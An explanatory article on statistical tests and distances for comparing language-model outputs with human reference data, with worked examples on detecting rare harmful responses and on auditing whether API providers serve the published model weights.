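# Comparing AI outputs with human reference data: statistical tests and how well they cover rare events

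## What does it mean to compare a model's outputs with human data?

Researchers often judge a language model by comparing its outputs with human reference data, which is a sample of human responses, actions or event rates. They give the model the same questions or tasks and check whether the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain. Social scientists do this to find out whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. Safety evaluators do it because human conduct offers a benchmark for how much bad behaviour to expect from anyone doing the same job. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which judges whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Such tests are old and well understood, and they detect broad differences well. They are much worse at detecting a difference confined to one response in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and those rare responses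 can matter most for safety.

### Turning outputs into data

A statistical test needs counts or measurements, so a language model's text must first be turned into numbers. This is easiest with multiple-choice survey answers. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to answer opinion questions as a member of some region, age group or income bracket, giving a single letter for each answer. The data for each question are then two rows of counts, one for people and one for the model, showing how often each option was chosen.

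Sometimes the answer is already a number. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats operations management experiments, in which participants make business decisions such as how much stock to order, and compares the models' decisions with the human ones.

Severity is harder to measure because someone has to grade it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a medical benchmark built from real consultations between doctors. Panels of specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on how far the benefit outweighed the harm, and classified the harm that a wrong choice could do. The researchers could then use these ratings to score any answer to a case, whether a physician or a model wrote it.

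Researchers can also represent free text as a vector, a list of numbers. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and nominalizations.

Each of these conversions discards information that later statistics can't recover. A polite refusal and a set of dangerous instructions might have very similar grammar, so an evaluator who cares about harm needs a score that changes with the level of harm. Severity grades therefore matter more here than counts of past-tense verbs.

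### Samples, distributions and tests

A distribution assigns a probability to every value, or range of values, that a response could take. The evaluator can't observe it directly and has only a sample, a finite set of responses drawn from it. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, an early measure of the gap between machine and human text, point out that the trained network and the decoding algorithm (the rule for picking each next word) together define a model's distribution. The prompts matter just as much, so changing them creates a new distribution to compare.

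The empirical distribution function gives, for each value x, the share of a sample at or below x. For five severity grades of 5, 10, 10, 30 and 45, the function is 0 below 5, then rises to 0.2 at 5, 0.6 at 10, 0.8 at 30, and 1 at 45 and above. Several standard tests compare two samples by measuring the gap between their empirical distribution functions. The tail is the region of extreme values that holds a small share of the probability. On a severity scale, the worrying tail is the upper one, where both functions have nearly reached 1.

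A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the human distribution and the model's distribution are equal. It also needs a test statistic, a single number for how far apart the two samples lie. Some gap will always appear by luck, so the evaluator has to know how large a gap luck alone would produce. The permutation test, which Hong and colleagues use, finds out by shuffling:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data.
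2. Pool all the responses and remove the labels "human" and "model".
3. Deal the pooled responses at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat many times, and record how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the real one.

That last share is the p-value. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels carry no information, so the real split should look like any other split.

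Suppose three human responses have severity grades of 10, 20 and 30, and three model responses have grades of 40, 50 and 60. The averages differ by 30. There are 20 ways to split the six grades into a human group and a model group of three each. Only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05, which they should fix before seeing the data. The cut-off sets the false-positive rate, which people often misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that the 5% is how often the test would wrongly reject over very many uses in which the null hypothesis and every other assumption are true. It isn't the chance that a particular rejection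 is a mistake, and a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% chance that the model matches people. Because false positives add up across tests, a model that matched people perfectly could still produce about 25 rejections on the 498 survey questions Hong and colleagues used.

The simple permutation test assumes independent responses, and human data often break that assumption. In the NOHARM study, 101 physicians wrote 606 answers, six each, and two answers by the same cautious doctor will tend to resemble each other. Shuffling the answers as if 606 different people had written them would understate how much the results could vary by chance. Wu and colleagues instead analysed the physicians' scores with a random-effects model, which allows for this clustering.

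Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given kind when it exists. In the example with six grades, even total separation between the groups gives a p-value of 0.10, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 cut-off, and its power is zero. With four responses on each side, total separation would give 2/70, or about 0.03, which is low enough to reject. Power depends on both the sample size and the kind of difference. A test that is nearly certain to detect a shift in the average can, with the same number of responses, almost always miss a difference in how often a rare event occurs.

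### Why "not significant" does not mean "the same"

In the six-grade example, every model response was worse than every human response, yet the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of significance therefore does not show that the model behaves like people.

*Statistical significance and its critics* traces the slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to the statisticians Altman and Bland, and adds that a test may be unlikely to give a significant result even when a real effect exists. A large p-value shows that the data would be unsurprising if the two distributions were equal. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's official guidance, also warns that the same data may be just as unsurprising if the distributions differ.

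Researchers often treat a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that between 76% and 85% of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% openly raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. Softer phrases like "the groups were similar" were counted as errors, so some of the researchers may have understood that their result didn't rule out an effect. Readers can easily make the same mistake when a safety report finds "no significant difference from the human baseline", since the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

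Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends tools that can support a claim of no meaningful difference. One is the confidence interval, which gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. Readers can see whether that range still includes a harmful rate ten times the human one.

### Three questions that get confused

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one:

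1. Are the two distributions identical?
2. How far apart are they?
3. Does the model enter a harmful region more often than people do?

An ordinary two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, and a language model's outputs and human data almost never do. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that in practice a test of exact equality will always reject once the sample is large enough, because no model is a perfect copy of what it imitates. The evaluator therefore learns nothing when the test fails to reject on a small sample, and a rejection on a very large sample is expected anyway.

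Asking how far apart the distributions are seems more sensible, and many researchers report a distance instead of a p-value. Hong and colleagues object that the choice of distance is arbitrary and that nobody knows what value counts as large. Both objections are fair, but the p-value they propose instead does not measure the size of a difference.

The choice of distance measure can change whether a model appears to match human data. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares simulated answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The models looked close to the experts by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure, but most of them fit poorly by a chi-square distance. The results differed because the models gave too much probability to rare options.

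To judge whether a model's distance from human texts is large, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts and measured the distance between them. All seven models were farther from the human texts than that. This is a sensible check, but two random sets from one human corpus differ only by sampling error, which shrinks as the sets grow. Exceeding that distance is therefore closer to showing that model and human texts are not distributed identically than to showing that the difference matters.

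Equivalence testing reverses the usual hypotheses. Liu and Gandy's null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at least some margin θ, so rejecting it gives positive evidence that they are close, with a controlled risk of error. Researchers have to choose θ, and the guarantee covers only what the distance measures. If rare events barely affect the distance, a model could pass the test and still produce dangerous outputs in rare cases.

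Counting harmful responses requires a definition of the harmful region. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a severity score r(y) for each response y and a threshold τ. A response falls in the region if r(y) is at least τ. The exceedance probability is the probability that a response falls in this region. The evaluator then compares the model's exceedance probability with that of people.

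The comparison tests only whether a model does harm more often than people, since doing harm less often is not a failure. Greenland and colleagues recommend a one-sided test for questions of this form, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. The result also applies only to the prompts used in the comparison. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially and caution that their probabilities are controlled reference measures and should not be read as rates in deployment.

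A model can do well on one of these questions and very badly on another. A model that gives everybody the same mild reply clearly differs from people, perhaps by a lot, but its replies never fall in the harmful region. A model that matches people perfectly except for one catastrophic reply in a thousand is very close to them by most measures, and only a question specifically about the harmful region would single it out.

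### Two ways to go wrong in the tail

A model can lack rare behaviour that people show or produce rare behaviour that they don't. Pillutla and colleagues drew this distinction for machine-written text in general, calling the first a Type II error and the second a Type I error. These names are unfortunate because statisticians already use them for a test's false negatives and false positives.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gives a recent example of human behaviour that is missing from a model's outputs. In an earlier study, 201 people read about an employee who learns that his colleagues misled customers and either reports it or keeps quiet, then wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4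 12B, a small Google model, complete a sentence about the employee's motive 100 times per version, and 0% to 1% of the completions named such a wish. Part of the gap may come from the slight difference between explaining a motive in your own words and finishing someone else's sentence.

The model could also give the answers that were missing under the original prompts. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%.

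When a model's outputs lack the tails of the human data, they are often less varied overall. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated shopping decisions, found that models track which offers people prefer but give a much narrower range of answers than people do, so they act more like predictors of a single typical response. In the operations experiments, too, LLaMA-70B's answers clustered around a few values, while people's were spread out.

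Excess behaviour includes the endlessly repetitive text that older models produced and people almost never write, and the surplus probability on rare options in the security survey. It also includes what worries safety evaluators most, a model that occasionally does something harmful that hardly any person in its position would do. Missing behaviour can also matter for safety (a content moderator that never classifies anything as malicious will let some malicious content through), but the two failures need different remedies, and a single distance between distributions doesn't show which one produced it. An average can even hide both, because a model that never gives the moderately bad responses people sometimes give, but occasionally gives a terrible one, can have the same average severity as people.

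### A running example

Invented numbers make the excess kind easier to study. Take 1,000 human responses and 1,000 model responses, each with a severity grade from 0 to 100. The human grades spread evenly from 0 to 50. The model's grades follow the same pattern, except that 10 of its responses, or 1%, score 90. As a formula, this is a mixture:

model = (1 − ε) × human + ε × harmful, with ε = 0.01

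In the formula, each response's grade comes from the human distribution with probability 0.99 and otherwise from the harmful distribution, which here always gives 90. ε is the excess rate, the share of the model's outputs that fall in a harmful region where human responses rarely or never fall. A real sample of 1,000 responses drawn this way would usually contain between 4 and 16 harmful ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has exactly 10 harmful responses and spreads the other 990 evenly.

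The human distribution function rises linearly from 0 at grade 0 to 1 at grade 50. The model's function rises linearly to 0.99 at grade 50, stays flat until grade 90, and jumps to 1 there. For any threshold above 50 and up to 90, the exceedance probability is 0 for people and 0.01 for the model.

The example is simpler than real data, which makes the evaluator's job easier than it would be in practice. Some people do behave terribly, and finding no grade above 50 in 1,000 human responses would not prove that the probability of one is zero. Harmful responses would also vary in grade, and some would overlap with the worst human ones.

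## Which tests and distances are used, and what does each compute?

The methods an evaluator can use depend largely on the form of the data. Severity grades are single numbers, survey answers are categories, and a text may be represented as a vector of dozens of features. In the formulas below, F and G are the empirical distribution functions of the human and model samples, n and m are the numbers of responses in those samples, and N = n + m.

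### Five human scores and five model scores

Suppose five human responses have severity grades of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40, and five model responses have grades of 20, 25, 35, 45 and 90. The two distribution functions change only at these ten grades, so a short table covers the whole scale.

| From grade | Up to grade | F (human) | G (model) | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
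| 10 | 15 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 30 | 35 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 35 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 40 | 45 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 45 | 90 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Here D is 0.6, reached between grades 15 and 20, where three of the five human grades lie at or below x and none of the model's do. There are 252 ways to split ten different scores into two groups of five, and 90 of those splits give a gap of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 0.36. With samples this small, only total separation (D = 1) is significant at the 0.05 level.

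For large samples there is no need to shuffle. Hong and colleagues use the standard approximation, which rejects the null hypothesis when

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

where α is the false-positive rate. The first square root is about 1.36 when α is 0.05. The approximation assumes continuous scores. When many responses share a value, as on a five-point scale, the test rejects less often than it should, and a permutation test is safer.

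*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) applied the KS test to practice medical interviews. It compared the replies of doctors playing patients with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered the same questions from a script for each case. Over 2,194 turns, D was 0.30 for the number of different words in a reply, 0.29 for the total number of words and 0.06 for the number of sentences, all significant. With about 2,200 replies on each side, the formula puts the 5% cut-off near 0.04, so even the small difference in sentence counts (averages of 1.36 and 1.23) is significant. The p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes the replies are independent and they came from only 44 conversations.

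### Other tests for single scores

The KS statistic ignores every gap except the largest. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps at all N observed scores, written z:

C = (nm/N²) × Σ [F(z) − G(z)]²

In the example, the squared gaps sum to 1.16 and C is 0.29. This test is good at detecting a modest gap that persists along much of the scale.

The Anderson–Darling (AD) test also adds up squared gaps, but it gives them unequal weights:

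A² = (nm/N²) × Σ [F(z) − G(z)]² × 1/(H(z)[1 − H(z)])

H is the pooled distribution function, the share of all N responses at or below z. The sum leaves out the highest score, where H is 1 and the gap is zero. The weight is 4 in the middle of the pooled data, where H is 0.5, and rises to about 11 where H is 0.9 and about 101 where H is 0.99. Gaps near the ends of the scale get more weight because both functions have to be close to 0 or 1 there, so chance produces smaller gaps and a gap of a given size is more surprising. In the example, the gap is 0.2 at both grade 25 and grade 45, but the gap at 45 counts 2.8 times as much. A² for the example is 1.57.

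A permutation test can supply p-values for all three statistics. *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) uses this approach. In its simulations, KS was the most powerful test for detecting a difference in the centre of a distribution, and AD was the most powerful for detecting one in the tail.

The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether one group tends to score higher than the other. It estimates

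P(model > human) + ½ P(model = human)

by comparing every model score with every human score. In the example the model's score is higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives 0.8, with a p-value of 0.15. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. It doesn't mean that the distributions have the same shape. If every human response had a grade of 50, and half of the model's had 0 and half had 100, the result would be exactly 0.5.

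Researchers often choose the Mann–Whitney test because it doesn't assume normal (bell-shaped) data. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people's ratings of a character called Person X with ratings by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original plan was to use t tests, which compare averages and work best with roughly normal data. But the ratings were far from normal, and Claude's hardly varied, so the main analysis used Mann–Whitney tests instead. The median rating was 1.75 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude.

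Two groups' answers can differ in shape or spread even when neither group tends to give higher answers, so some researchers test ordering, shape and spread separately. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asks people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply, and compares their answers with three tests. KS compares the whole distributions. The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the same probability as Mann–Whitney but allows the two groups to have different spreads. The Brown–Forsythe test compares the spreads, using each answer's distance from its group's median. A model that gives the typical human answer every time could pass the Brunner–Munzel test but fail the other two.

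KS, Cramér–von Mises, AD and Mann–Whitney depend only on the order of the scores. If the model's worst response had a grade of 50 instead of 90, it would still be the highest of the ten, and none of the statistics would change. An evaluator who wants to know how bad the worst responses are needs a different measure.

### Comparing categories

Suppose 100 people answer a question with three options, and their answers split 50, 40 and 10. A model answers the same question 100 times, and its answers split 70, 30 and 0.

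The chi-squared statistic compares each count with the count to expect if both groups had the same distribution. Hong and colleagues write it as

T = Σ [(Zⱼ − n·cⱼ)²/(n·cⱼ) + (Z′ⱼ − m·cⱼ)²/(m·cⱼ)]

Zⱼ and Z′ⱼ are the numbers of human and model answers that chose option j, and cⱼ is the share of all answers that did. The pooled shares are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so the expected counts are 60, 35 and 5 for both the humans and the model. T is 14.8, and the third option contributes 10 of that because the formula divides by the expected count, which gives rare options a lot of weight. A model can therefore look close to human experts on one measure and far from them on a chi-square distance, as happened in the security survey. The method requires independent answers. The usual chi-squared table also requires expected counts that aren't too small (about 5 is the traditional minimum), but a permutation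 test doesn't.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

In the example, the total variation distance is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, so 20% of the answers would have to move to another option to make the two distributions match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory:

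KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. Its value depends on which distribution is p. In the example, it is 0.15 when p is the model's distribution, but infinite when p is people's, because one person in ten chose an option that the model never did. Researchers commonly avoid the infinite value by giving unused options a small probability, but then the result depends on the probability they pick. With 0.001 the divergence is 0.41, and with 0.0001 it is 0.64.

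The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, r = ½(p + q):

JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite, but it is easy to misread because researchers use different versions. For the same answers in the example, it is 0.047 with natural logarithms, 0.067 with base-2 logarithms, and 0.26 if the researcher takes the square root of the base-2 value, as some software does.

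### Ordered answers and the Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats a move from "very safe" to "somewhat safe" like a move from "very safe" to "not at all safe". The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the answers move. For single scores it is the area between the two distribution functions:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The last column of the table adds up to 23, so W is 23 grade points. When both samples have the same size, an easier way to find W is to sort both lists, pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on, then average the differences. The pairs here differ by 15, 15, 20, 15 and 50, which also gives an average of 23. Unlike the rank tests, W changes with the severity of the worst response. If the model's 90 became a 50, W would fall to 15.

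The Wasserstein distance requires meaningful gaps between answers. Numbering the answers on a survey scale from 1 to 4 assumes that the steps are equal, and an option such as "Refused" has no place on the scale. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using two measures to compare versions of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with answers to the World Values Survey. They used the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale for questions with ordered answers, and total variation for questions with unordered ones. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so the researchers could average them over 193 questions.

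A model can have a good average on such measures and still simulate people badly. A model that gave each answer to the right share of people but to the wrong individuals would have a Wasserstein distance of zero. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which simulates individual participants, therefore also checks whether people who scored high on a questionnaire get high simulated scores. Williams and colleagues looked for another kind of failure by computing the correlations between questions. The patterns of correlations in two random halves of the human data had an agreement of 0.999, while randomly scrambled data gave about 0. Neither of their two methods for making the model answer like particular groups got above 0.16.

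### Why a test gives a p-value and a distance needs a yardstick

Total variation is 0.2 in the three-option example whether each side has 100 answers or 10. The p-value from the chi-squared statistic is below 0.001 with 100 answers on each side, but about 0.65 with 10, split 5, 4, 1 and 7, 3, 0. This is because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. A distance alone doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance.

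Hong and colleagues argue for tests and raise two objections to earlier survey studies' use of Wasserstein and KL values on their own. First, the choice of measure is arbitrary. Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence could change the conclusion, and the Wasserstein distance needs a defined distance between answer options, which multiple-choice questions often don't have. Second, a researcher can judge a value that isn't extreme only against a baseline, and choosing that baseline can bring back the subjective judgement that the number was supposed to replace.

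The proposed analysis computes the chi-squared statistic T for each question and each group of respondents, and finds its p-value by permutation. A second analysis repeats this with the KS test and its theoretical cut-off as a check. The results give, for each group, the share of questions on which the test rejects equality and, for each question, the share of groups for which it does.

The second objection is stronger, and permutation answers part of it by showing how large T would be by chance. Permutation can't remove the first objection, because somebody still has to choose the statistic, and that choice determines which differences the test detects easily. The KS check also needs an order for the options, which is the same problem the paper finds in the Wasserstein distance. In the three-option example, listing the second option first would cut D from 0.2 to 0.1. The share of rejected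 questions is also hard to interpret as a measure of how badly a model does, because it would rise if the researchers collected more answers.

*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) reports tests that reject equality between human and machine-generated text, although some of the distances underlying those rejections are small.

A distance is easier to interpret when compared with others from the same data. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) makes this comparison for the labels that human annotators and models gave to passages from speeches. With detailed labels, the total variation distance was 0.49 between a group of models and the annotators, 0.45 between two halves of the annotators, and 0.75 for a randomized model. By this measure, the models disagreed with people only slightly more than people disagreed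 with each other. With broader labels, the distances were 0.32, 0.19 and 0.59, so the models were clearly further from the annotators than the annotators were from each other. The distances between annotators may be slightly too high, because each half contains fewer annotators and small groups differ more by chance.

### Texts and other many-dimensional outputs

Vectors with 67 features have no natural order, so they have no single distribution function to plot. Testing each feature separately would miss differences in how features combine. Methods for such data start from similarities or distances between pairs of responses.

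Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives a high value to similar responses and a low value to dissimilar ones. Its square is

MMD² = average k within the human sample + average k within the model sample − 2 × average k between them

If the human and model responses come from the same distribution, a human response should be about as similar to a model response as to another human one, and the terms of MMD² nearly cancel. The simplest kernel scores a pair of responses 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. For the three-option question, the chance that two random answers agree is 0.42 for two human answers, 0.58 for two model answers, and 0.47 for one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.42 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06.

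Vectors almost never match exactly, so they need a smoother kernel. Nieth and colleagues used the common Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The bandwidth σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. If it is too small, every text resembles only itself, and if it is too large, all texts look alike. They set σ to the median distance between pairs of texts, a standard rule of thumb. They computed the median once for each kind of writing, using only human texts, so that they could compare different models on the same kind of writing. A distance on news reports isn't comparable with one on spoken conversation, because the kernel is different.

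The MMD estimate also depends on the sample size. Nieth and colleagues used a version that includes each text's similarity to itself, which makes MMD² positive even for two samples from the same source. The distance between sets of human texts fell sharply as the sample size rose from 50 texts to 400, and the upper limit of that distance was about 0.0025 at the 600 texts they chose. An MMD value therefore means very little without its kernel, bandwidth and sample size.

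Energy distance replaces the kernel with ordinary distance:

E = 2 × average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are human responses, and Y and Y′ are the model's. In the ten-score example, the average distance between a human and a model grade is 27.4, and the averages within the groups are 14.4 and 25.6, so E is 2 × 27.4 − 14.4 − 25.6 = 14.8. *Persistent Convolution* (2026) gives the usual test statistic, which is E multiplied by nm/(n + m). Energy distance is closely related to MMD and doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, but it depends on the units of each feature, so a feature with large values can outweigh the others.

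*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses an energy test on answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, after a second model has turned them into vectors. It compares answers to different wordings of one question, with no human sample. In studies that do compare a model with people, a measured difference might likewise be due only to the wording of the question.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

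Evaluators can also let a machine-learning system look for the differences. The classifier two-sample test, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out in its usual form, works like this:

1. Label every human response 0 and every model response 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and put some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
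4. Measure its accuracy on the responses that were put aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% that guessing would achieve.

If the distributions are equal, the classifier's accuracy on t test responses is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4t) (*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, 2023). With 1,000 test responses, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The formula holds only if the test responses were not used to train the classifier.

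The accuracy also works as a distance, and the appendix to *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) discusses its relation to total variation (TV). With equal numbers on each side, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ TV. In the three-option example, the best strategy is to guess "model" for the first option and "human" for the other two, which is right 60% of the time, as the formula predicts for a TV of 0.2.

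*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that the estimates are biased if the classifier does worse than the best possible one. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the distributions are the same, or that the classifier was too simple or had too little training data. The usual version also loses information by counting only right and wrong guesses. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that this version is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel, and describes a variant that also uses the classifier's confidence.

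*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) applies the method to social media replies. It trains BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on equal numbers of human and machine replies and averages the accuracy over three runs. The closer the accuracy is to 50%, the better the imitation. *Just Be Human* (2026) classifies respondents instead of texts, using their answers to tests of cognitive biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. In each of 13 rounds, it leaves one model or adversarial system out of the training data, then tests the classifier on the one left out. This check is harder and more informative because a classifier can otherwise succeed by learning the quirks of models it has already seen.

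People can also act as the classifier, which makes this a Turing test. In the virtual patient study, 50 students each judged ten dialogues with a doctor playing the patient and ten with GPT-4o. They correctly identified 81% of the human dialogues and 42% of the GPT-4o dialogues. Their overall accuracy was about 62%, so they could tell the two apart better than by guessing. They leaned towards answering "human", which raised their accuracy on the human dialogues and lowered it on the GPT-4o dialogues. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model met the classical criterion for passing.

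### Model equality testing and what followed it

Much of the recent work on two-sample tests for language models compares one model with another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models serve the weights that Meta published. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, and customers would have no direct way of knowing. The researchers compared a sample of completions from the published weights with a sample from the provider to test whether the two distributions were equal.

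Their test uses MMD with string kernels, which work directly on text and need no feature counts. The kernel compares two completions only if they answer the same prompt. They tried three ways to score the similarity:

- The one-hot kernel gives 1 to identical completions and 0 to all others.
- The all-substrings kernel counts every string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that two completions share.
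- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token.

With enough data, the first two kernels can detect any difference. The Hamming kernel can miss some differences however large the sample, but it performed best on small samples. Two 50-token completions are rarely identical, so the one-hot kernel often has no matches to count, while the Hamming kernel still provides some information from each pair. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Its power was much lower against 16-bit precision, the mildest change.

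The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints. They considered both full and 16-bit precision acceptable, so they flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from both. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Because MMD is also a distance, they could measure how large the deviations were. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model.

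An evaluator could use a human sample as the reference, but the Hamming kernel would then be a poor choice because it compares texts position by position. Adding one word at the start of a sentence can remove nearly all the matches. Two texts that give the same advice in different words would look unrelated, so the test would mostly detect differences in style.

Later work found weaknesses in the original test and developed alternatives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the original test's power stayed below 0.2 against quantized versions of smaller models. Running the same model on different serving software could also cause the test to give false results.

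Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one response per prompt from the provider. They drew many responses to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model, scored them all by how predictable their tokens were, and recorded where the provider's response ranked, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A one-sample Cramér–von Mises test checks this over all n prompts:

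ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction. This test had more power than both MMD and KS in their experiments. They also considered a provider that sends only a share q of requests to a different model, which is the same mixture as in the running example, with q in place of ε. The design might suit human comparisons because human answers are usually the expensive part. An evaluator could collect one human answer per prompt and rank it among many cheap answers from the model.

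*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's tokens with those an auditor gets from a trusted copy of the model using the same random seed, which largely avoids comparing distributions. The two should choose nearly the same tokens, and in the paper's tests over 98% matched exactly. The method could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It has no human equivalent, since nobody can rerun a person with the same seed.

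The approach of Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, is closer to a survey. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, many times over, and test each question separately. They then merge the p-values with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, its formulas are

T = average of tan[(0.5 − pᵢ)π], and p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

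If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and four others give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one informative question can still produce a low combined p-value when the other four are uninformative. The combined p-value also remains approximately valid when the individual p-values are correlated, which would help with surveys where the same people answer every question. Five questions and 250 requests were enough for high detection rates across 240 pairs of models.

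Miao and colleagues also found that changing settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) could lead to a rejection even when the model was the same. The test detects a difference between two sets of outputs but can't identify its cause. When one set comes from people, a rejection could result from the model, the prompt, or the way the researchers recruited the human sample.

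## What have these comparisons found about language models and people?

Language models often come close to the typical human answer, but their answers usually vary less than people's do. Researchers have only recently begun to check this variation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using models in place of human participants. Thirty-five compared only averages or other group-level results, eleven compared distributions, and six compared a model's predictions with the answers of particular people.

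Most of the evidence comes from surveys, business decisions and everyday writing. It doesn't measure harm, and the newest models studied date from early 2026.

### The right effect with too little spread

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* compares 11 models with people on nine experiments about business decisions. The human data are unusually good because at least two research sites had recently repeated each experiment with new participants. The models range from LLaMA 3B, a small open model from Meta, to GPT-4. A model passed an experiment if its answers showed the same effect in the same direction as people's, with a p-value below 0.01. Qwen-72B, the largest of four models from Alibaba, passed seven of the nine, and the 7B version passed three.

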